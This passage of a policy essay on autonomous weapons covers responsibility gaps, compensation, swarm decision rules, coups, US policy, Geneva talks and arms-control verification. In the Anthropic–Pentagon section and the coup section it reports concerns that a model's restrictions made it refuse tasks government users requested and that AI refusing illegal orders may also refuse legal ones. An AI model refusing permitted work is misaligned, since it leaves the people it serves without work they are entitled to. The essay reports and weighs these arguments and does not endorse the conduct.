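*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies that Sparrow's commander is still to blame, having chosen to activate a weapon that could foreseeably make mistakes. HCSS (2025), a Dutch security research institute, likewise argues that unpredictable weapons leave no moral responsibility gap, even if they leave a legal one. These replies justify holding commanders responsible for the risks they take. But a commander who accepts a tiny risk after careful testing makes the same choice whether or not an ambulance happens to drive past, so it would be unfair to punish the unlucky commander as a killer and praise the lucky one.

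A senior officer could avoid some of this unfairness by volunteering to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it, but the victims' families would know who was accountable, and an officer who refused would reveal a lack of confidence in the weapon.

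*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the view that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. One way to defend that conclusion is to compare the weapons to bridges, which society accepts have a small risk of failure. If a swarm fails more often than the agreed standard allows, the people who let it do so are at fault. If a swarm that meets the standard hits an ambulance, the strike is a terrible accident. But engineers and officials drive over their own bridges, while an army would be setting the acceptable risk for other people.

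Human soldiers who kill the wrong people often go unpunished too. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken the hospital for a building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, because it judged the attack unintentional. Critics of autonomous weapons should therefore not assume that courts punish every wrongful death caused by humans. But investigators could at least work out what each person at Kunduz had done wrong, and an error inside a neural network may be much harder to trace.

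### Making states pay

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) proposes that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not they broke the law, so no one would have to prove guilt for victims to be compensated. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money. Crootof first developed the idea for autonomous weapons, where she proposed strict liability, under which a state pays even if everyone took proper care.

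Strict liability gives a state reason to use a weapon less often as well as more carefully. Suppose one mission in 200 destroys an ambulance and kills three people. If the state pays $1 million for each death, the average cost is $15,000 a mission, so missions of little military value are no longer worthwhile. After Kunduz, the United States paid about $6,000 for each person killed. At that rate the average cost would be $90 a mission, much less than the price of a drone, so the payments would hardly affect the army's decisions.

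The broader proposal also avoids a perverse incentive. If states had to pay only for harm done by autonomous weapons, they might use soldiers even where machines would kill fewer civilians. But powerful states would have to agree to pay, and a rich one might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians. Payments from a treasury also would not give victims satisfaction or help avoid collective blame, whereas Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishing a guilty person does both.

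*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four responsibility gaps: there is nobody to blame, nobody can explain the decision, public bodies give citizens no explanation, and nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Compensation through war torts would mainly strengthen the motive for prevention. The victims' families would still need an investigation to learn why the swarm attacked.

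### When no single drone made the decision

That investigation might find that no drone had identified a launcher with high confidence. Suppose the swarm attacks when its combined confidence passes 90%, and six drones each report a 60% chance that the ambulance is a launcher. If the software starts from even odds and treats the reports as independent, each report multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the combined confidence is 92%. But identical drones with similar views tend to share errors, so the right figure may still be close to 60%.

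A person chose the rule for combining the reports, probably months before the attack, so swarms make the important human decision harder to find but do not remove it. The programmer who wrote the rule may not have known how similar the drones' views would be, and the commander may not have known the rule existed. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls this a "many hands" problem, in which many agents interact to produce a collective action.

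The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) compares three ways of organising a swarm: each drone must meet its own targeting threshold, the operation depends on the group as a whole, or a leader decides for the rest. With a leader, the decision is easy to locate, but an enemy who deceives the leader deceives the whole swarm. According to the article, responsibility is easiest to trace when each drone has its own threshold, because people's confirmations are explicit and recorded. That is true only if people confirm the targets, since thirty drones that each apply a software threshold involve no more human judgement than one leader does.

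Oktenli, who wrote the article, wants lawyers to examine the combining rule before an army fields the swarm, and he wants records that nobody can alter. In the hypothetical case, such records could show that six weak reports had produced one confident decision, but not whether the reports were true, since an enemy might have spent weeks feeding the drones false data.

### Could machines obey the law better than soldiers?

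Soldiers might also have attacked the ambulance, for example if it failed to slow down at a checkpoint and they feared a bomb. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually behave better than soldiers. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin proposes an "ethical governor", a program that would check every planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

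There is good evidence that soldiers fall short of ethical standards. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. But this does not show that machines would do better. The ethical governor could forbid attacks on ambulances and still allow this attack, because the recognition software had labelled the ambulance a launcher.

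To test Arkin's claim, researchers would have to compare people and machines in the same situations, including bad weather, decoys and attempts to surrender. If soldiers make one wrongful attack in every 1,000 encounters, a machine would have to complete about 3,000 encounters without an error before researchers could be 95% confident that it was better. A major software update could make those results out of date. There is no good public evidence from a trial like this, and Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines meet the standard.

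A machine that makes fewer errors per attack could still kill more civilians. If it halved the error rate but its low cost led an army to attack four times as often, the number of wrongful attacks would double.

Remotely piloted drones give some reason to doubt that keeping operators out of danger is enough to prevent mistaken killings. On 29 August 2021, American personnel followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours, then struck it with a drone because they believed the driver was preparing a bombing. He was an aid worker. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The crew was in no physical danger, but commanders feared another attack after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport three days earlier.

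### Does being killed by a machine violate dignity?

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made mistakes and a general answered for every death. They argue that killing someone is wrong unless another person recognises them as human and judges their death necessary. On this view, killing a soldier because software matched them to a target profile treats them as an object.

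Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* develops a version of this objection in which weapons must express respect for enemy fighters. A 2016 response with the same title argues that the supposed difference between autonomous and accepted weapons is an illusion. An artillery crew may never see the people it kills, and it gives no individual consideration to a soldier its shell buries in a trench. Human involvement does not guarantee respect. In its "signature strikes" in Pakistan, the United States used remotely piloted drones to attack unidentified men, because their behaviour resembled that of militants.

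Acting on the objection would also lead to more civilian deaths if machines turn out to be more accurate. Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill five. Insisting on soldiers for the sake of dignity would mean five more deaths, and the civilians would probably choose the machines. Defenders of the objection can reply that some limits should hold even when breaking them would save lives, as many people believe about torture. That reply is much more convincing for weapons that hunt people than for drones that attack radars, missiles or empty vehicles.

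### Does war become easier to start?

Voters usually notice when their own soldiers die, which gives governments a reason to avoid war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that replacing soldiers with machines would weaken this restraint. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons harm no more civilians than soldiers do, and still expect more wars, because attacking a weaker country would provoke less opposition at home and rivals of similar strength would risk more small clashes. They also fear that governments could hide war crimes more easily with fewer soldiers present, but they test none of these predictions.

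The American drone campaign in Pakistan gives some support to the argument that countries use force more often when it is easier to use. The United States carried out about 50 strikes there from 2004 to 2008, and about 120 in 2010 alone, without sending in an army, which would have been far harder to justify to the American public and to Pakistan. But the number of strikes fell to about three in 2016, although the drones were no less capable. Making force easier to use therefore does not always lead to more of it, and nobody knows how many of the strikes replaced more destructive attacks.

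The 2011 intervention in Libya is better evidence about democratic control. American law requires the president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration argued that this limit did not apply to the operation, which included strikes by remotely piloted drones, partly because there were no American ground troops and the risk of American casualties was low. Most of the intervention relied on crewed aircraft, so the argument did not arise because of drones, but it would be easier to make about a force with no crews.

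Public opinion appears to matter less than critics fear. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke reported experiments in which the effect of drones on Americans' support for military action depended on the circumstances. Autocrats may need less encouragement to go to war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers and has kept fighting despite enormous losses.

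Reducing the political risk of using force could also strengthen deterrence. A promise to defend an ally is easier to believe if few lives would be lost keeping it. But RAND's wargame suggested that a rival may doubt the promise if the government is unwilling to risk its own soldiers.

Parliaments could insist on knowing when a government uses autonomous weapons. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can keep all the records needed to establish its responsibility under international law without showing them to its legislature or the public. It proposes a system for notifying legislatures. Notification would help only if lawmakers were willing to act on it.

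### A leader who needs no soldiers

Rulers who want to use force against their own people normally need soldiers to obey. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, members of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

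Autonomous weapons could remove this check. Suppose everyone who knows about a planned coup has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If the plan needs 500 officers, exposure is almost certain. If it needs ten people with access to the drones' control software, the chance is about 10%. A leader would still need technicians, fuel and spare parts, but could rely on far fewer people, most of whom would not have to face the victims.

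Simmons-Edler and colleagues say weapons that replace soldiers threaten representative government unless states guard against tyrannical use and sabotage. The economics blog Noahpinion, in *The future of war is the future of society*, predicts that drones will make infantry obsolete because people are becoming more expensive and machines cheaper. The post does not discuss coups, but if its prediction is right, rulers will have one less reason to keep large numbers of citizens loyal.

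No leader is known to have seized power with autonomous weapons. Governments have used remotely piloted drones against their own citizens. In January 2022, an Ethiopian drone strike killed more than 50 people at a camp for displaced families in Tigray. The strike shows that drone crews will sometimes carry out such attacks, but because Ethiopia also had a large army fighting there, it doesn't show that a government with drones can do without its army's consent.

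In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar recommend building military AI that refuses to help with a coup and preventing any one person from controlling too much of it. These safeguards can weaken deterrence. If several officials have to approve a launch, an invader can prevent it by killing one of them, and software that can refuse illegal orders may also refuse legal ones.

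A state can ease this conflict through its choice of weapons. Sea mines and boats that attack landing ships are little use against a crowd in the capital. A would-be dictator could do far more harm with small drones that recognise people, but a state that mainly fears invasion by sea does not need many of them.

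## What rules govern the delegation of force, and can they hold?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of armed conflict applies to them, and some states have added their own policies, which they can change when they like. In November 2026, diplomats in Geneva gave themselves two more years to write an international text, without deciding whether it will be binding.

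### The law that already applies

An army that launches a swarm has the same legal duties as one that fires artillery. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) lists three of them: distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate harm to civilians, and taking feasible precautions to protect them.

Proportionality is probably the hardest of these to hand to software. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A drone's camera can count the people near a fuel truck, but the truck's military value depends on whether an offensive is about to start or a ceasefire is an hour away. A commander can replace this judgement with a fixed rule that is easy to program, such as no attacks within 100 metres of a house. But the rule would block some lawful attacks on important targets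 and allow some unlawful ones, such as an attack on a trivial target beside a crowded field.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine, before using a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but carries out its own legal reviews. Governments review their own weapons and rarely publish the results, so the reviews do little to reassure a rival.

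These reviews suit weapons that stay the same. Suppose a review takes three months and the manufacturer changes the recognition software every three weeks. By the time the lawyers approve one version, the manufacturer has produced four more. The army can fight with old software that the enemy has learned to fool, or it can treat each update as too small to need a review. The lawyers also have to consider where the army will use the weapon, because a program that works well against an armoured column may target mostly civilian vehicles in a city.

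### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" it requires. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and its use, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander who understands a swarm and decides where and when to launch it may therefore satisfy the directive, even if nobody sees the individual targets.

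Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to understand its controls. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask for instructions.

Most autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon reaches troops, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. Three kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

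- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has selected
- supervised defences that protect crewed ships, bases or deployed drones by firing at objects such as missiles, and not at people
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against equipment, such as jammers

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review by three senior officials in cases of urgent military need, so weapons could skip it during a war, when the pressure to deploy them untested is greatest. The directive does not ban any type of weapon. It is also a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

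### The revision ordered in June 2026

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who helps decide which weapons enter development, answered that the policy "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited lessons from the Iran war and the need for weapons that find sea mines on their own in the Strait of Hormuz.

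The following month President Trump ordered the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to NDTV.

That deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest public version and outsiders cannot tell what has changed, if anything. The Pentagon may have finished a new one without announcing it, as it did when it revised its targeting doctrine in April.

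Michael gave Ernst an example that suggests what he would like to change in the policy. An American interceptor in orbit might have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch. If satellites needed 30 seconds to confirm the launch and the interceptor took 50 seconds to arrive, a person would have 10 seconds to approve the shot. The missile would have no crew, so the case for automating the shot resembles the case for automatic guns on warships. Michael also wanted the policy to recognise different levels of risk and to change more often. It would be sensible to have different rules for interceptors and for drones that hunt trucks. Frequent changes could keep the rules up to date but would make it harder for another government to rely on them.

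### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could turn parts of this policy into law through the annual defence policy bill. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different version 18 to 9 in June, but in July the full Senate did not get the votes needed to begin debate. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text.

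The Senate committee's bill includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). How much the provision would change depends on what counts as authority. A commander who launches a swarm and never sees its targets could claim to have exercised authority over all its attacks, and the Pentagon can read its own directive the same way. A rule requiring a person to approve each target would be much stricter and would rule out most of the weapons in the outer layer of the Hellscape plan for Taiwan.

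The House bill would create a programme to record, analyse and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, including in systems troops already use. This is a modest measure, but it could warn every unit that uses the faulty software before its next mission.

In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) interprets many provisions in both bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged lawmakers to add robust safeguards.

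### Anthropic and the Pentagon

An AI supplier can also try to set limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later asked for assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

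Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate fundamental rights. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations its product could support. It also feared that a model trained to refuse some tasks might fail in the middle of an operation.

After months of negotiation failed, in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned its products across the government. Anthropic sued in two courts. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

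On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader order to contractors.

MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions in Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He therefore found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded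 Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that under the ruling a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

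The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Lin's decision protects Anthropic from the wider bans. After the appeal ruling, Anthropic said it was considering its options, including asking the full appeals court to hear the case.

Both sides based their case partly on reliability. Anthropic feared that a model would attack when it should not, and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse when it should attack. Either failure could kill people. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to exclude a supplier whose limits it considers dangerous, without deciding which failure is more likely or whether autonomous weapons are lawful. Company terms are therefore a weak check on a government that can find another supplier, and they cover little of the software in drones, most of which comes from other firms. Michael's complaint about a private company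 inserting its opinions into the chain of command also has some merit, since voters can't remove a company's managers. That is an argument for Congress to set the limits, which it had not done.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States and Russia nevertheless accepted the non-binding text that the convention's expert group agreed in September 2026. It contains a definition, provisions on human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life, and a requirement that users can understand the weapon's expected effects, according to the session transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs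 at the last minute.

In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. A year earlier, the General Assembly had only asked the experts to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations".

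The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on binding rules. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year deadline, because years of open-ended discussion had let a few states use the consensus rule to block progress.

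The United States proposed five more years of expert work towards a non-binding instrument. Its reasons, according to a working paper that Edwards quotes in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026), are that existing law already covers the weapons, that non-binding rules are quicker to update, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that joined it. The working paper also claims that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

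These reasons vary in strength. Autonomy can spare civilians by guiding a missile more accurately to a target that a person has chosen, but no good public evidence shows that it spares them when drones search for targets themselves. Non-binding rules do not always change quickly. The United States issued its directive in 2012 and took more than ten years to revise it, while the convention's members took 16 years, not much longer, to amend their binding protocol on mines.

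Russia told the September session that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. On the first day of the conference, it blocked the agenda by objecting to the European Union and campaign groups taking part as observers. Campaigners suggested that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its weapons in Ukraine. Israel also opposed binding measures, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

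Early on 21 November the conference agreed to a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open, A News reported. Campaigners called it a weak mandate that put off the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the new mandate goes further than the last one, which covered only elements of an instrument, but any state can again block a treaty in 2028.

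Counts of the states in favour vary because they measure different things. The 163 votes were for negotiating an instrument. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries that want it to be binding and more than 70 that are ready to start negotiating. Reuters reported that about 100 states backed binding rules at the conference.

### China's position

China was one of the nine states that abstained in October, and it did not openly oppose binding rules as the United States, Russia and Israel did. In September its delegate welcomed the experts' text, supported further development of rules within the convention, and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus. This position leaves China free to support or oppose a binding treaty, and insisting on consensus preserves its power to block the result. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted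 by The Straits Times, called this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but on very few weapons. In a 2022 paper it proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those that meet all five of these conditions: they are lethal, operate without any human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn on their own beyond what people expect. A drone with a working off switch would fall outside that definition. China could therefore support such a ban and still field nearly any swarm its commanders would want.

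### What happened to earlier limits

Rules can survive in peacetime and fail when they become costly. Past agreements had very different results.

| Agreement | What states gave up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Sinking merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety | Germany and the United States abandoned them in the Second World War |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | A whole class of weapon, with no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
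| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, with inspections | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 after American accusations of Russian cheating |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Armies have largely respected it |
| Anti-personnel mine ban, 1997 | Mines that people set off | More than 160 states joined; five neighbours of Russia withdrew in 2025 and 2026 |

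The submarine rules are the most worrying precedent. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant crew lost its main protection, much as a drone that waits for a radio command is vulnerable to jamming. The United States had accepted the rules and criticised Germany for breaking them in the First World War, but it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Blinding lasers were much easier to give up because they added little to the weapons armies already had.

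The mine ban had more mixed results. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left because they feared a Russian invasion, but Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed. The United States never joined, yet it hardly used such mines in the three decades after 1991, so a treaty can influence states outside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons might also influence the major powers without their joining, though probably only on weapons they don't badly need.

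### Checking what the software does

Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could count missiles and watch crews destroy them. But a semi-autonomous drone can be physically identical to an autonomous one, and an army can turn one into the other by updating its software or changing a setting.

Inspecting a sample of drones would help only briefly. Suppose 5% of a force of 10,000 runs forbidden software. Inspectors who examined 60 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. But the owner could load legal software before the inspection and reinstall the forbidden software the next day. Inspectors who could read the code might also learn how to design decoys that fool it, so few armies would allow such inspections.

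A state could allow its drone software to be checked without revealing it by giving its rival a digital fingerprint of the approved version, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the program. After a disputed attack, a neutral laboratory could compare the fingerprint with the software in an unexploded drone and read the drone's log. This could show that the attack broke the rules, but most attack drones destroy themselves, and the laboratory could not check drones that nobody recovers.

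Engineers could also build a physical lock that keeps the warhead unarmed until a person sends a coded radio command. Inspectors could check the lock more easily than millions of lines of code, but an enemy could jam the command, which is the problem autonomy was meant to solve. A state that expects heavy jamming would have a strong reason to omit the lock or bypass it. Limits on range, warhead size or storage near a border are easier to verify because they do not depend on software, although Operation Spiderweb showed that lorries can carry drones across a border.

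### Limits that might be easier to keep

Some proposals would leave most autonomous weapons legal. The ICRC wants to ban those whose effects the user cannot predict and those designed or used to target people. The second ban would still allow autonomous drones to search for warships, radars and tanks, under further restrictions. Taiwan could therefore keep most of its sea defences, and pilots on the shore could still direct small drones against landing troops. A country that expected infantry to cross a land border on foot, under heavy jamming, would give up more.

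A ban on targeting people would be hard to verify, because a drone must recognise people to avoid them, and the same network could be used to target them. Video of attacks could reveal a pattern, but a hit on a soldier in a jammed area would not prove that the drone was autonomous, since a pilot can still control a drone there through a fibre-optic cable. The wreckage may not show who chose the target either. Even so, a ban would make it harder for an army to buy these weapons openly, train with them or sell them abroad.

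Human control over nuclear weapons has attracted wider agreement. The United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain it in 2022, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. Leaders give up little by making this promise, because they already have good reasons to keep that decision for themselves. A president could still make the final decision based on a false warning from software, so a stronger agreement would also cover the warning systems.

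Hotlines do not require either side to give up a weapon, but they fail if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart called after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An agreement on drone incidents could include measures that need no call, such as minimum distances between patrols and a radio signal that identifies an aircraft as uncrewed. Each side could see within days whether the other was following these rules, which makes them easier to maintain than a promise about hidden software. Both sides would probably switch the signals off in a war.

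### Does restraint invite attack?

Opponents of new limits argue that a careful state would obey them while its rival cheated, and that the rival might then attack because it expected to win. The danger depends on how much of an advantage the rival gains by cheating and how long it can keep the cheating secret.

Suppose a state that cheats on a weapons limit gains 10 points a year, compared with mutual compliance, until its rival finds out. Both sides then deploy the weapon, and the cheating state loses 4 points a year against the same baseline. If its government looks 20 years ahead, it gains from cheating only if it can hide it for nearly six years. If the government expects a war within two years and looks no further, it needs to hide it for only seven months. These values are invented, but they help explain why states near Russia left the mine treaty while more distant ones stayed. Limits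 are therefore probably easiest to agree before a crisis.

Supporters of limits reply that a state can obey a rule about autonomy without having a weak force. It can build large numbers of drones, disperse them and keep people in charge of attacks. Such a force may deter an invasion well enough where communication links are likely to survive. The state can also insist that its obligations end if the other side breaks the agreement.

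They could add that restraint is quick to reverse. Some weapons count as semi-autonomous only because policy forbids their autonomous mode, so a state could obey a ban for years and abandon it within hours of an attack. A rival would therefore gain little by striking a state just because it obeyed. But software never tested in autonomous mode might fail or hit the wrong targets on the first day, and a state that does test it gives its rivals reason to suspect it is preparing to break the ban.
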